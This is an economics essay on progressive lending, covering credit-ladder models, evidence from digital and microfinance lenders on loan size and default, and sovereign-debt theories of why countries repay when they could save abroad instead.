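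In Egli's model, a ladder of growing loans may also fail to identify bad borrowers. According to *Simultaneous Borrowing and Saving in Microfinance* (Dasgupta and Roy Chowdhury, 2021), a bad borrower can pass for a good one, who always repays, until she gets a larger loan, and then default on it with certainty. The impatient trader does the same.

In Shapiro's (2015) *Microfinance and dynamic incentives*, lenders don't know how much each borrower values future loans, and they offer better terms as the risk of default falls. In all but one of the model's several equilibria, every borrower eventually defaults, even the most patient. Almost all borrowers default in the efficient equilibrium as well, according to Dasgupta and Mookherjee (2023) in *A theory of progressive lending*. The general pattern is much the same when people can borrow from several lenders at once.

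This differs from the ladder above, where 35 borrowers in every 100 repay for ever, because that ladder assumes a trader earns 20 percent on a loan of any size. Suppose the lender adds a $200 loan and a patient trader can earn only 10 percent on it, because her stall can't sell that much stock. Repaying the $200 loan for ever is worth $200 to her, while defaulting is worth $220. She therefore repays the smaller loans and defaults at $200, one step later than an impatient trader would default if the ladder stopped at $100. A lender that keeps raising the limit for customers with good records may eventually offer a loan that even the most patient won't repay.

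### Starting again at the bottom

If a defaulter can go to another lender who has never heard of her, a ladder gives even the patient trader no reason to repay. If she repeatedly climbs to $100, defaults and starts again at $25 elsewhere, her prospects at the start of each climb are worth about $410, compared with $176 if she repays for ever.

In Ghosh and Ray's model, small first loans, perhaps at higher interest rates, discourage borrowers from defaulting and moving to a new lender. These loans also test new customers. Some borrowers are natural defaulters, who never repay, while everyone else repays in equilibrium, so a lender can tell them apart after one period. Established borrowers keep repaying to avoid going through the test again with a new lender.

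With the numbers used here, the test would have to be severe. A patient trader repays $100 only if starting again is worth less than about $89 to her. An established relationship is worth $200, so the test must delay it long enough to cut its value by more than half. At a β of 0.9, that takes eight periods with almost no credit, since 200 × 0.9⁸ is about $86. A milder test would be enough if other lenders sometimes recognised her.

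The arrangement depends on there being enough natural defaulters. If they were rare, lenders competing for customers would have little reason to keep newcomers' loans small. Ordinary borrowers would then default, because they would lose almost nothing by starting again. Ghosh and Ray find that below a certain share of natural defaulters, keeping ordinary borrowers from defaulting also requires refusing credit to some people at random, whatever their records.

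The usual alternative is for lenders to look into a newcomer's past, but they have to be thorough. In a related model by Ghosh, Mookherjee and Ray (1999), in *Credit Rationing in Developing Countries*, a defaulter applies to a new lender each period, and that lender discovers the old default with probability p. Measured against a borrower in good standing, her prospects are worth a fraction

(1 − p) / (1 − βp)

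With a β of 0.9, a defaulter whom lenders catch half the time is still 91 percent as well off as a borrower in good standing. If they catch her nine times out of ten, she is 53 percent as well off. When borrowers have better outside options, lenders make smaller loans at higher interest rates. Ghosh and colleagues keep the loan size constant to make the model manageable, but note that a schedule that changes over time can make one side better off without hurting the other.

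### Loans that grow with the borrower's wealth

Dasgupta and Mookherjee object that models with hidden types all predict default, whereas microfinance borrowers repay almost everything. In their own model, loans grow because the borrower is getting richer, and no one ever defaults. The lender can see how much she produces, owes and invests, knows how patient she is, and never lends more than she will be willing to repay.

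The lender offers credit at its own cost of funds and help that makes the borrower's business more productive, such as training or access to better markets. The lender can commit to a long-term plan. A borrower who defaults loses both the credit and the help. She can still save and run the business alone, but it becomes less productive, and this loss is the sanction for default. Dasgupta and Mookherjee also describe a version in which a defaulter loses part of her equipment instead.

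At each date the plan depends only on the borrower's net wealth, which is what she has just produced minus what she owes. If she is poor, the lender next lends her the most she would still choose to repay, which is less than her business could use. She invests some of what she earns, so her net wealth rises. An extra dollar is worth more to her if she stays than if she leaves, because she can put it to better use with the lender's help. Staying therefore becomes more attractive relative to leaving as she gets richer, and the lender can safely raise the loan.

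The borrower's wealth approaches but never reaches a threshold at which she can afford the most efficient level of investment. At that threshold, the loan would stay constant forever and she would keep repaying it. The impatient trader defaults when her loan stops growing, but the lender sets this borrower's final loan so that she still prefers to repay.

How much can a lender safely lend at the threshold? If her business would earn Δ less each period after a default, Dasgupta and Mookherjee's equations put the loan at

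**βΔ / (1 − β)**

With a β of 0.9 and a productivity loss of $5 a period, the lender can lend the borrower $45. Interest brings the debt to $50 by the next period. She repays $50 and borrows $45 again, so she pays a net $5 each period, which is what the lender's help is worth to her. The result holds for any sanction above zero, but a small sanction supports only small loans. A theorem of Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff shows that with no sanction at all, the lender can't lend anything.

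Such limited sanctions seem realistic. Dasgupta and Mookherjee cite an estimate by Kuvshinov and Zimmermann that a government's default costs its country 2.9 percent of GDP at first and 4.3 percent at the peak five years later, and that the effect is gone after ten years. A poor household that defaults on a microfinance loan typically keeps its land and tools.

With a β of 0.8, the trader would also keep repaying for ever at the top of her ladder if a sanction for default cost her at least a fifth of the loan. Suppose a defaulter lost a tenth of her stock and equipment. A trader with $100 worth would repay loans of up to $50, and one with $200 worth would repay up to $100. If the lender waited for the trader's stock and equipment to double before doubling the loan, the trader would never default. The lender in the original example doubles the loan each time the trader repays, whether or not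 she has more to lose.

Savings can also keep a borrower repaying. In Dasgupta and Roy Chowdhury's model, a borrower deposits her profits with the lender, who keeps them if she defaults. Her deposits serve as growing collateral, and the loans grow with them or at least never shrink. Once she has saved enough for a large investment, such as renting a proper shop, the lender returns her savings and stops lending, because it would have no way to make her repay after that. She never defaults under this contract, partly because the lending ends in time. If she could use every technology in the economy on her own, no contract would give her a reason to keep repaying.

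### Why the models disagree

| Model | Lasting trait the lender can't see | Who defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Armendáriz de Aghion and Morduch | None | Everyone who gets the second loan |
| Egli | Whether the borrower is good or bad | Bad borrowers, possibly only once the loan is large |
| Ghosh and Ray | Whether the borrower is a natural defaulter | Natural defaulters, on the first loan |
| Shapiro | How much the borrower values future loans | Almost everyone, eventually |
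| Dasgupta and Mookherjee | None | Nobody |

Much of the difference arises because the lender in the trader example can't observe how patient each borrower is. If it knew each borrower's β, it would lend nothing to impatient traders and $100 to patient ones from the start. Nobody would default, but loans wouldn't grow either. Loans grow in that example only because the lender is unsure about its customers, and some of them take advantage of its uncertainty. Dasgupta and Mookherjee's lender has no such uncertainty and starts small because the borrower is poor.

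But a bank can know its borrower and still not be repaid. Armendáriz de Aghion and Morduch's bank loses the second loan because both sides know there won't be a third. By contrast, Dasgupta and Mookherjee's borrower always has another loan ahead of her and some productivity to lose, and she can't default and then borrow from a lender who hasn't heard about it. Dasgupta and Mookherjee describe this as an ideal setting, in which the lender is her only source of credit and she doesn't change her mind about how much the future matters.

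Borrowers also have to believe the lender's promise, because they have less reason to repay this loan if they doubt that the next one will come. Dasgupta and Mookherjee assume that the promise is believable, arguing that large microfinance institutions and the International Monetary Fund last a long time and have reputations to protect. That seems fair for those lenders, but less so for a new lending company whose funding might run out.

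In a version of the model with uncertain productivity, a bad shock can reduce the borrower's wealth, but the lender bases the new loan on her new circumstances, so she still prefers to repay. Many actual credit ladders are much cruder. A lender that sets limits by the number of past repayments may well offer more than a customer is willing or able to repay. *How Borrowers Respond to Dynamic Incentives* reports, for instance, that first-time digital borrowers who got larger loans for reasons unrelated to their own risk were more likely to default.

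In response to the objection that microfinance borrowers almost always repay, Dasgupta and Mookherjee point out that less than 10 percent of microfinance portfolios worldwide are more than 30 days overdue, and that every microfinance institution in India, Bangladesh and Vietnam in a 2017 database uses progressive lending. They concede that many of these institutions also rely on group liability, which their model leaves out.

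A lender can have a low default rate on loans even when a high share of its borrowers eventually default. Suppose the lender in the trader example takes on 100 new customers every period. By the twenty-third period it has 940 loans outstanding, 700 of them to patient traders who have already repaid $100 at least once. In that period 30 newcomers default on $25 and 35 impatient traders default on $100. Those 65 defaults are about 7 percent of the loans, even though 65 percent of new customers eventually default.

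## What borrowers on credit ladders do

Many borrowers can default even when few loans do, as in the trader example. This happened at a company that has lent small sums through a smartphone app in an African country since 2015. About 9 percent of its loans ended in default, but half of its borrowers eventually defaulted.

Stacy Carlson analysed these records in a 2018 draft, *Dynamic Incentives in Credit Markets*, and later published the work with Quang Nguyen as *How Borrowers Respond to Dynamic Incentives* (2025). The published abstract still includes the main results on first loans and repeat loans, but without figures, and it omits eventual default and the draft's estimate of the best ladder. The numbers for all of these therefore come from the draft.

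The full records cover 400,000 borrowers and two million loans. Carlson's analysis uses 341,011 of those loans, made to 85,170 people up to July 2016, and follows the borrowers until September 2017. A new customer starts with $10 or less. Customers who pay enough instalments on time move up to a larger loan, and those who repay late stay where they are or move down. Anyone who falls 90 days behind counts as a defaulter and can never borrow from this lender again. The ladder went up to $500, but no one in the sample got past $400. Most borrowers climbed slowly, and the average loan was $25 by the fifth loan and $45 by the tenth.

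A typical first loan was $10 for three weeks, with a flat fee of 8 percent. A loan that small isn't worth suing over. Most digital borrowers can't get bank loans anyway, so a bad report to a credit bureau doesn't frighten them much. The lender therefore relied on promising larger loans and threatening to refuse future ones. It told customers only that paying on time would help them qualify for larger loans, so they had to guess from experience how fast their loans would grow.

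### A larger first loan

The lender gave larger loans to people it considered safer, so comparing borrowers with large and small loans would be misleading. Carlson avoided this problem by using a cutoff that the lender applied in late 2015 and early 2016. Everyone applied for $10. The lender approved applicants whose risk score was above the cutoff and refused the rest, who could then reapply for $5. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff were almost equally risky, and none of them knew their score. If the default rate jumps at the cutoff, loan size is the likely cause.

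Doubling the first loan raised the chance of default on it by 7.7 percentage points, at a time when 17.7 percent of new borrowers defaulted. Other ways of fitting the data gave increases of 6.1 and 8.2 points. The increase disappeared when the lender began giving nearly everyone $10, and returned when the lender brought the cutoff back. Larger loans are more tempting to keep and harder to repay, and Carlson couldn't tell how much each effect contributed.

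Borrowers who started with $10 were no more likely to eventually default than those who started with $5. The larger loan seems to have brought forward defaults that would have happened later.

### A larger second loan

For second loans, Carlson used changes in the rule for moving up to a larger loan. From mid-2015 the lender gave a larger loan only to customers who had paid a certain share of their instalments on time. It lowered that share by 25 percentage points in November 2015, restored it in December, and lowered it again for a month in March 2016, without telling anyone. A customer with a middling record on a $10 loan got $20 in November or March, but only another $10 in between. Customers with better records got $20 throughout.

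Carlson compared how default changed in the two groups as the rule changed, so anything that affected both equally, such as a bad month for the whole economy, cancels out.

| Outcome | First loan of $10 instead of $5 | Second loan of $20 instead of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Default on that loan | Up 7.7 points (average 17.7%) | Down 2.9 points (average 5.0%) |
| Default at any time | No clear change | Up 8.6 points (average 50.9%) |
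| Number of loans taken | About one fewer | 0.3 fewer |
| Size of last loan | No clear change | About $14 larger |

For every 100 borrowers, the upgrade prevented about three defaults on the second loan, but about nine more people defaulted in the end, so defaults on the third and later loans must have risen by 11 or 12.

One would expect this result if some borrowers, like the impatient trader, were waiting for a bigger loan and defaulted once their loans stopped growing. A borrower whose second loan is still $10 may conclude that growth has stopped, while one who receives $20 may expect $40 next. *How Borrowers Respond to Dynamic Incentives* attributes the result to experienced borrowers taking an increase as a sign that more credit will follow.

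But postponement can account for only about three of those 11 or 12 later defaults, because moving a default to a later date doesn't change the total. Without the upgrade, the other eight or nine borrowers would not have defaulted while Carlson was following them. Carlson's explanation is that borrowers sometimes find they no longer need the lender, and those who have moved up faster owe more when this happens, so they are more tempted to keep the money. Alternatively, they may have been unable to repay. An upgrade moves a borrower up one step, so the loans that follow are larger too, and more people end up owing more than they can repay.

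Carlson's main evidence for a strategic motive is how quickly people borrowed again. Among those who took their second loan within a day of repaying the first, the upgrade cut default on the second loan by 4.8 percentage points. Among slower borrowers it made almost no difference. The quick borrowers may have been trying to qualify for larger loans sooner, but someone who needs another loan within a day may also be very short of cash, and $20 would help her more than $10. Borrowers had made no payment on 76 percent of the defaulted loans. This suggests deliberate default, but on a loan of three or four weeks, someone who lost her job in the first week could also pay nothing.

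The comparison between the two groups also has a weakness. Customers with middling records may have had a harder time between December and February than customers with good ones, for example because holiday spending or school fees strained their budgets more. The estimate for eventual default also adjusts for the number of loans each person took, which the upgrade itself could have changed. This matters little, since without the adjustment the estimated increase is 9.5 points.

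### The most profitable ladder

The draft also estimates which ladder would earn the lender the most. In its model, borrowers differ in how much they would lose by defaulting, and they expect the next loan to grow as much as the last one did. Any loan may also turn out to be the last one a borrower needs or can afford. Carlson estimates the chance of this at no less than 13.6 percent per loan, so at least half of borrowers would reach their last loan by the fifth.

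Borrowers default early if their loans grow slowly, as in the trader example, but fast growth leaves them with large debts when they stop needing credit. In the baseline calculation, the lender does best by making a first loan of $10 and each later loan about 1.49 times the previous one.

There are reasons not to take this figure too literally. A ladder that steep reaches $362 on the tenth loan. Carlson notes that the lender's tenth loans averaged $45; its average step was about 1.5, but it held many customers back. The best step also falls to 1.29 if the chance of reaching the last loan is 40 percent, and Carlson finds that higher chances like this fit the lender's actual profits better.

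The calculation also seems to understate the lender's loss from default. It subtracts only the cost of funds, which Carlson sets at 10 percent, so a default on a $100 loan counts as a $10 loss even though the lender also loses the $100. Including the lost principal would probably favour slower growth in loan size. With its central assumptions, the model also predicts that a larger first loan would reduce default, the opposite of what happened. The trade-off between slow and fast growth is still plausible, but I wouldn't use the 1.49 figure to set credit limits.

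### Promises about the next loan

A larger loan changes both what the borrower owes now and what she expects later. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, changed only what borrowers could expect later. They worked with a South African company that mostly made four-month loans, typically at about 200 percent a year. It mailed offers at randomly chosen interest rates to about 58,000 former clients with good records, and 4,348 of them took out a loan. After clients had completed the paperwork, the branch manager told some of them, also chosen at random, that their rate would apply to any further loans over the next year if they stayed in good standing. The others got the rate for one loan only. The rate averaged 3.5 percentage points a month below the company's usual one, so the promise was worth a lot to anyone who expected to borrow again.

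The promise cut default by 13 to 21 percent, depending on the measure. The share of accounts that went to collection, which averaged 12 percent, fell by 2.5 percentage points. Larger discounts had larger effects. Clients didn't know about the promise when they applied, so it can't have attracted more reliable people. In the repayment condition, it raised the continuation value and left the sum due unchanged. This evidence that borrowers respond to what they expect from a lender later is cleaner than the evidence from the African upgrades.

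The borrowers who defaulted may not have had the money to repay. Karlan and Zinman couldn't see why a loan went unpaid, so their model assumes that everyone who can pay does, and that the prospect of cheaper credit makes people try harder to be able to pay. They also measured default only on the current loan, so they would have missed any clients who kept paying while the cheap credit lasted and defaulted afterwards.

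Text messages can have a similar effect. *Gender Differences in Reactions to Fintech Loan Collection Mechanisms* (Huang, 2024) reports an experiment with 17,545 borrowers on an online lending platform. Plain reminders reduced late payment, and messages that added a social or financial incentive reduced it further. *Gender Differences in Reactions to Enforcement Mechanisms* (Bao and Huang, 2023), which presents the same experiment, says that one message promised a lower rate on the next loan. The effect of plain reminders suggests that some people pay late because they forget, not because they are defaulting strategically or cannot pay. *Helping Borrowers Recover from Loan Default* (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2025) also finds that basic reminders substantially increased repayment of overdue digital loans in sub-Saharan Africa, although few borrowers settled their debts.

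*Estimating the effects of dynamic repayment incentives on loan performance* (Pulak Ghosh, 2025), a trial in India registered in August 2025, tests the ladder more directly. A digital lender told half of a group of new borrowers that timely repayment would qualify them for a loan three times as large. It told the other half that they could qualify for a loan 1.1 times as large. The registration contains no results. The main outcome is whether borrowers keep up with their current loan. Both patient borrowers and those waiting to default on a larger loan should do so, so the researchers would also have to track repayment of the tripled loans to tell the two groups apart.

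### Larger loans and the ability to repay

A larger loan can reduce default even when no ladder is involved. Dobbie and Skiba (2013), in *Information Asymmetries in Consumer Credit Markets*, studied payday loans in the United States, which range from $100 to $500 and fall due on the borrower's next payday. Some lenders offered them in steps of $50, up to half of a customer's pay for two weeks, so someone who earned $600 could borrow $300 but someone who earned $590 could borrow only $250. They compared people on either side of such steps and found that a $50 larger loan reduced default by 22 to 33 percent. A different method, applied to states with different lending rules, gave a reduction of 17 to 23 percent.

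People who chose larger loans were more likely to default because riskier customers asked for larger loans. A lender that looked only at its own records could easily conclude instead that large loans cause default.

Carlson's draft cites the payday result as a parallel to its own finding on second loans, since payday borrowers might repay to keep a larger credit line. Dobbie and Skiba doubt this explanation because the lenders said they made exceptions to the limit on second loans. They also suggest that a larger loan might pay for a car repair that keeps the borrower in work, or save the borrower from taking a more expensive loan elsewhere. Their data cover only first loans, and on the African lender's first loans, default rose with loan size.

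The African borrowers who got $20 may have repaid more often because they hoped for still larger loans. This explains the results better than the usefulness of $20 does. If usefulness were the only reason, a first loan of $10 should have been easier to repay than one of $5, and it wasn't. But people on their second loan are also a different group, since those who defaulted on the first have already dropped out.

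Rising limits can also lead people to borrow more than they can repay. In *Liquidity defaults and progressive lending in microfinance*, Cecchi, Koster and Lensink (2021) invited 271 microfinance clients in rural Bolivia to play a borrowing game in which some players' limits rose from round to round. Once the limits no longer constrained their borrowing, these players defaulted through inability to repay more often than players without rising limits. A constant high limit worked better than one that rose in steps.

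Cecchi and colleagues suspect that players treated the limit as a guide to how much they could afford. A borrower who has repaid every earlier loan may trust the lender's next limit more than her own judgment, even when the lender has raised it automatically. This explanation is speculative, and a game can't reproduce the pressures of real debt. But Carlson (2018), in *Essays in financial innovation and development*, reports that the African lender's customers almost always borrowed the maximum available. Carlson takes this as a sign that they were short of cash, though people who relied on the lender's judgment would do the same.

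If rising limits work this way in practice, some of the extra defaults after the African upgrades may have come from people who intended to repay. Whether or not the default was strategic, a lender would see a borrower repay several small loans and then default on a larger one.

Researchers can also use games to measure how often people repay when defaulting would earn them more. Anett John ran one with 645 microcredit borrowers, in a study that a journal accepted in November 2025. The design separated what players could pay from what they chose to pay. Repayment was high under a rigid contract and substantially lower under a flexible one. Players who cared only about their own earnings would have done the reverse, rarely repaying under the rigid contract and repaying more under the flexible one. Many players therefore behaved like commitment types under one contract but not the other, so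 repaying against her own financial interest doesn't prove that a borrower will always repay.

### Planned fraud and changes of mind

Some borrowers build a good record solely to exploit it. In credit-card lending this is called bust-out fraud. The fraudster opens several accounts, sometimes under a false identity, and pays on time until the limits rise. She then spends up to the limit on every card and disappears. Some fraudsters also make payments that later bounce, which can free up credit for a few days and let them spend more than the limit.

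A borrower gives up very little to build a clean record. Suppose she opens ten cards with limits of $500 each and the banks later raise each limit to $3,000. The most she can borrow without repaying rises from $5,000 to $30,000. To earn the increase, she only has to use the cards for things she would have bought anyway and pay the bills.

The impatient trader also knows from the start which loan she won't repay. Whether a default is fraud depends on what the borrower intended when she took the money, and a borrower who meant to repay can still default strategically later. For example, a cardholder may intend to pay and then find cheaper credit elsewhere, decide to leave the country or learn that her bank won't lend her any more. In Carlson's model, borrowers don't know in advance which loan will be their last, so they can't plan to default on it. Waiting for a larger loan isn't necessarily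 dishonest either, according to the draft, since a borrower may have a real use for a large loan and little use for small ones.

Borrowers may also change their minds about repaying if they doubt they will get another loan, and the African lender's customers had reason to doubt it. At the end of the period Carlson studied, a fifth of them had repaid their last loan, applied for another and been refused.

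Before the default, the record of a borrower who plans to default can look exactly like that of someone who means to repay and later changes her mind. Afterwards, false personal details, bounced payments and several accounts drained within days suggest a plan, while partial payments and calls to the lender suggest someone in difficulty. A customer who simply stops paying may leave no clue, and her bank can easily record a planned fraud as an ordinary bad debt. Counts of bust-out fraud therefore depend heavily on how lenders classify their losses.

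Better terms on future loans won't deter a borrower who plans from the start to default, and larger limits let her take more. A lender has to catch her through identity checks or keep her limit low. A borrower who decides to default only later had a reason to repay until something weakened it. Her lender may be able to respond in time if it watches for changes in her circumstances, such as a new source of credit, as well as for missed payments.

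## When a defaulter can do without lenders

A borrower may stop needing her lender if she finds a new source of credit or builds up savings, which she can use without persuading anyone to trust her. Savings pose a problem for the theory of Eaton and Gersovitz, in which a country repays in good years because it expects to need credit in bad ones. If the country could get through the bad years on its savings, losing access to credit might not hurt it.

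Exclusion from borrowing can deter default when a country has no way to save. For example, a country might earn $140 and $60 from its harvests in alternate years and borrow at 5 percent. It ends each bad year owing $100. In the next good year, interest raises the debt to $105 and the country pays $25, leaving $80. In the next bad year, interest raises the debt to $84 and the country borrows another $16, bringing the debt back to $100. The country therefore has $115 to spend in good years and $76 in bad ones.

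If the country defaults and can't save, it has $140 in good years and $60 in bad ones. Suppose a 1 percent rise in spending is worth the same to it in any year, and its discount factor β is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. Repaying is then as good for the country as a steady $94.0 a year, and defaulting as good as a steady $92.6. It therefore repays, even though it pays lenders more in good years than it gets from them in bad ones.

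### Saving the payment

Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, assume that a defaulter can keep savings abroad, and this reverses the result. The country does better to stop paying when its debt peaks and put what it would have paid in a foreign bank.

In the good year after its debt has reached $100, the country refuses to pay the $25 and deposits $20 instead. A year later the deposit has grown to $21, and the country withdraws all of it to get through the bad harvest. The country is $5 better off in each year, and it can repeat this forever. In the good year it sets aside $20 instead of paying $25, and in the bad year it gets $21 from its bank instead of $16 from its lenders.

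| What the country does | Spending in good years | Spending in bad years | Equally good steady income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays | $115 | $76 | $94.0 |
| Defaults and can't save | $140 | $60 | $92.6 |
| Defaults and saves abroad at 5 percent | $120 | $81 | $99.1 |

The yearly gain of $5 is the interest on the peak debt, and a defaulter gains this interest under any predictable pattern of borrowing. Let r be the interest rate and D the peak debt. After defaulting, the country keeps savings equal to D minus what it would have owed under the contract. If D is $100, it has $20 in the bank when it would have owed $80 and nothing when it would have owed $100.

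Suppose that under the contract the country would have owed B at the end of last year and B′ at the end of this one. Its payment this year would have been (1 + r)B − B′. To keep its savings on track, it has to deposit

(D − B′) − (1 + r)(D − B) = **(1 + r)B − B′ − rD**

Each deposit equals the contract payment minus rD, the interest on the peak debt. When this amount is negative, the country withdraws money. Its savings never fall below zero, because under the contract it would never have owed more than D, so it never needs credit again.

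This is why the timing of the default matters. If the country defaulted at the end of a good year, when it owed $80, it would enter a bad year with no savings and no lender. When its debt is at its peak, the country is due to make a payment next, so if it defaults then, it can start its savings with that money.

At the moment of default, the gains are worth $105, made up of $5 at once and another $100 for the $5 gained in every later year. This equals the debt and interest the country refused to pay. Lenders who foresee this won't let the debt reach $100, but a lower limit doesn't protect them. If the debt peaks at $60, the country gains $3 a year by defaulting then, and if the debt peaks at $1, the country gains 5 cents a year. No positive debt is safe, so they never lend.

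The proof assumes only that the country prefers more to less, so it holds however much the country fears a bad harvest. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, wider swings in a country's income allow it to borrow more, but this is no longer true once the country can save on these terms.

A growing country's debt might rise for ever and so never peak. Bulow and Rogoff therefore measure debt against the market value of everything the country will ever produce, which they assume is finite. For a steadily growing country, this requires an interest rate above its growth rate. Debt can't exceed this value, so the ratio of debt to value has an upper limit. If the ratio peaks at 3 percent, a country that defaults at that point is better off by 3 percent of its income every year. If the value weren't finite, a country might pay old debts with new ones indefinitely, and lenders would not have to rely on it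 ever paying back more than it borrowed.

### Harvests that nobody can predict

A bank account is enough when good and bad years alternate, but when they come at random, several bad harvests in a row could empty it. The defaulter in Bulow and Rogoff's proof therefore buys insurance. The country pays an investor now, and next year the investor pays it a sum that depends on what has happened. That sum can be zero, but the country never has to pay anything more. Because the country pays in advance, its record of default doesn't matter to the investor.

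Suppose each year's harvest is equally likely to be good or bad. Under its loan contract, the country pays lenders $25 after a good harvest and receives $15 after a bad one, however many bad ones come in a row. It pays $5 a year on average, so at 5 percent interest the lenders' claim is worth $100.

After a good harvest, the country defaults and spends $20 on a policy that pays $42 if the next harvest is bad and nothing if it is good. The price is fair because the average payout is $21, which equals $20 plus 5% interest. The country buys the same policy every year and is better off than it was with its lenders, whether the harvest is good or bad. After a good harvest, it pays $20 for the policy instead of paying its lenders $25. After a bad one, it collects $42, spends $20 on the next policy and keeps $22, compared with the $15 its lenders would have given it.

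A defaulter can do without lenders only if several conditions hold abroad. Investors must compete, so that someone will always sell the country insurance at a fair price, and courts in the investors' own countries must make them honor the policies. The policies must pay out in the same circumstances where lenders would have helped. The old creditors must have no way to punish the country or seize its savings.

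If those conditions hold, the loan gives the country nothing it can't buy elsewhere for less. In the repayment condition, the outside option of a country that has saved its money is worth more than its continuation value, so only a sanction could make the country repay.

### How much sanctions can support

In Bulow and Rogoff's second theorem, creditors can also impose sanctions, and a country can borrow no more than the present value of the harm its creditors could do to it after a default. A good repayment record doesn't raise this limit.

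Suppose that a default would cost the country $2 a year in disrupted trade for as long as it stayed in default. If its debt peaks at $100, it still gains $5 a year from defaulting and saving, less the $2, so it defaults. At a peak of $40 the interest is also $2, and default no longer pays. In general, where S is the yearly cost of the sanction, the peak debt can't exceed

**S / r**

In Dasgupta and Mookherjee's model, the same formula, written with β, limits the final loan of the credit ladder, and the sanction is the borrower's lost productivity. The limit falls sharply if the sanction is temporary. The threat of losing $2 a year for only ten years supports a debt of about $15.

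Even these figures may be too high. Bulow and Rogoff point out that a country can usually bargain with its creditors and settle for less than the full cost of the sanctions. They also conclude that if a poor country's reputation for repayment never supported any lending, the country has nothing to lose by having its debts forgiven. Some people had argued that debt relief would harm such a country by ruining its reputation.

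Loan contracts provide some support for this view. Bulow and Rogoff argue that if lenders relied only on exclusion, they should be just as willing to have disputes heard in the borrower's courts. But according to Aguiar and Amador, governments typically borrow abroad under the law of a financial centre such as New York or London. That shows lenders place some value on legal rights, though those rights may still be too weak to account for the debts that governments carry.

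### When default spoils other relationships

Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe built a model in which a government that defaults loses the trust of its lenders and of others it deals with, such as workers. Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer (2009) describe it in *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default*. Some governments in the model are honest "commitment types" that always repay, while others, which Cole and Kehoe call normal, sometimes don't. Neither lenders nor workers know which type they face, and each group watches how the government treats the other.

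If the government dealt only with lenders, it could eventually default and live on its savings instead of borrowing, as in Bulow and Rogoff's proof. But workers also learn from a default that the government isn't honest, and they deal with it differently afterward. Savings can't make up for the loss of their trust. Panizza and colleagues note that the same argument could be made with depositors or foreign shareholders instead of workers.

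If losing trust would cost the government $3 a year, then by the formula above the government could borrow up to $60. In this sense Cole and Kehoe's model is consistent with the second theorem, since lost trust is a cost of default other than lost credit. Bulow and Rogoff had considered a similar case, in which default sets off a trade war. They accept that this could support some lending, but only as much as the trade war would cost the country.

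Unlike a trade embargo, a loss of trust doesn't require anyone to impose it, so the government can't negotiate it away with its creditors. It depends on what other people learn from the default. Workers who already consider the government dishonest won't change their behaviour, and neither will those who think that its treatment of foreign banks has nothing to do with whether it pays wages. A government with a clean record might therefore have more to lose than one with a bad record, but only if outsiders judge its conduct elsewhere by how it handles its debts.

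### When lenders can't commit either

The defaulter's plan depends on a foreign bank returning its deposit. Kletzer and Wright (1998), in *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter*, do not assume that the bank will. In their model, no court can force a borrower, lender or bank to pay, so each pays only when future dealings make it worthwhile. They find that lending can survive under these conditions.

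Kletzer and Wright also deal with a weakness in Eaton and Gersovitz's threat of permanent exclusion, which hurts lenders too because they lose a customer. After a default both sides could gain by starting again, and a country that expects this has less to fear from defaulting. In Kletzer and Wright's model, the lender stops paying out only until the country makes a payment that gives the lender all the gains from starting again, which may take a single period. The country ends up no better off than under permanent exclusion, but the lender has no reason to offer an easier deal because it already gets all the gains.

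Suppose the country defaults and deposits its $20 with a second bank, which is supposed to return $21 next year. With no court to enforce the deal, the bank will pay only if it expects profitable business with the country later. But sooner or later the country would owe the second bank money, and the first lender could then offer to take the country back in return for a smaller payment. The country would accept and leave the second bank unpaid. The second bank foresees this, so it expects no profitable business and would keep the $20. Because the country knows the bank would keep its money, it never makes the deposit.

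Kletzer and Wright call this punishment "cheat the cheater", and cite Avner Greif's research, which found something similar among medieval Maghribi traders. The punishment works only if the country is patient enough. In their example, national output varies by about 4 percent around its average, as it did in Latin America in the 1980s. Some lending is then possible if β is above 0.92 for a country that strongly dislikes risk, or above 0.955 for one that dislikes it a little less. A country that discounts the future at 5 percent a year, with a β of 0.952, could borrow in the first case but not in the second.

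The proof also shows only that lending is possible. The same model has another equilibrium in which nobody ever pays anybody anything, and the model does not determine which of the two occurs.

How far this answers Bulow and Rogoff depends on whether banks can refuse to repay a defaulter's deposits. Kletzer and Wright object that the original proof assumes the law binds foreign investors but not the borrower. Bulow and Rogoff had said that their conclusion didn't need this assumption, but it is plausible, since a New York bank that kept a customer's money would soon be sued. The bank might be able to withhold the money if earlier creditors had a legal claim to it, as Panizza and colleagues suggest. In that case the creditors' legal rights would protect the loan, as Bulow and Rogoff believed.

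Kletzer and Wright also assume that goods can't be stored, so without a bank their borrower can't carry wealth from a good year into a bad one. Real governments can, and the oldest way is to hold gold.

### What a defaulter can keep, and what it can insure

Eaton and Gersovitz had considered a defaulter's savings before Bulow and Rogoff raised the problem. They expected that creditors could seize much of what a defaulter held abroad, and noted that banks had impounded Iranian balances in late 1979 to offset Iran's debts to them. The defaulter might then be left with gold, which pays no interest.

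In the example with alternating harvests, gold would do almost as well as a bank account. The country puts $20 into gold in the good year and sells it for $20 in the bad one, so it can spend $120 in the good year and $80 in the bad. This spending is as good as a steady $98.5 a year, well above the $94.0 from repaying. Gold earns no interest, but the country no longer pays interest on a debt that was much larger than its savings.

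Foreign assets may also be safer than Eaton and Gersovitz expected. Panizza and colleagues explain that American law and similar laws elsewhere usually protect central banks' reserves from creditors, and that some governments have placed assets with the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland for extra protection. After Argentina's default, American courts refused to let creditors seize $105 million that its central bank held in New York. The protection is incomplete, and a government that lived on its savings would have more to lose than most. Bulow and Rogoff's companion paper, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, calls the assets that creditors could reach trivial next to what most poor countries owe. But creditors needn't recover much to prevent a default. In the example, seizing the $20 deposit would repay only a fifth of the debt, but it would leave the country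 with only its $60 harvest to spend in the bad year.

Savings replace credit less well when harvests are random. If the country saved the $25 it had refused to pay after a good harvest, it could replace the lenders' $15 after one bad harvest and most of it after a second, but then its savings would run out. An insurance policy that pays according to the harvest would solve this, but investors may not sell one, because a court might find it hard to verify that the harvest had failed even if everyone could see it. The country's own lenders could take the failure into account informally, so the country might repay something to keep them.

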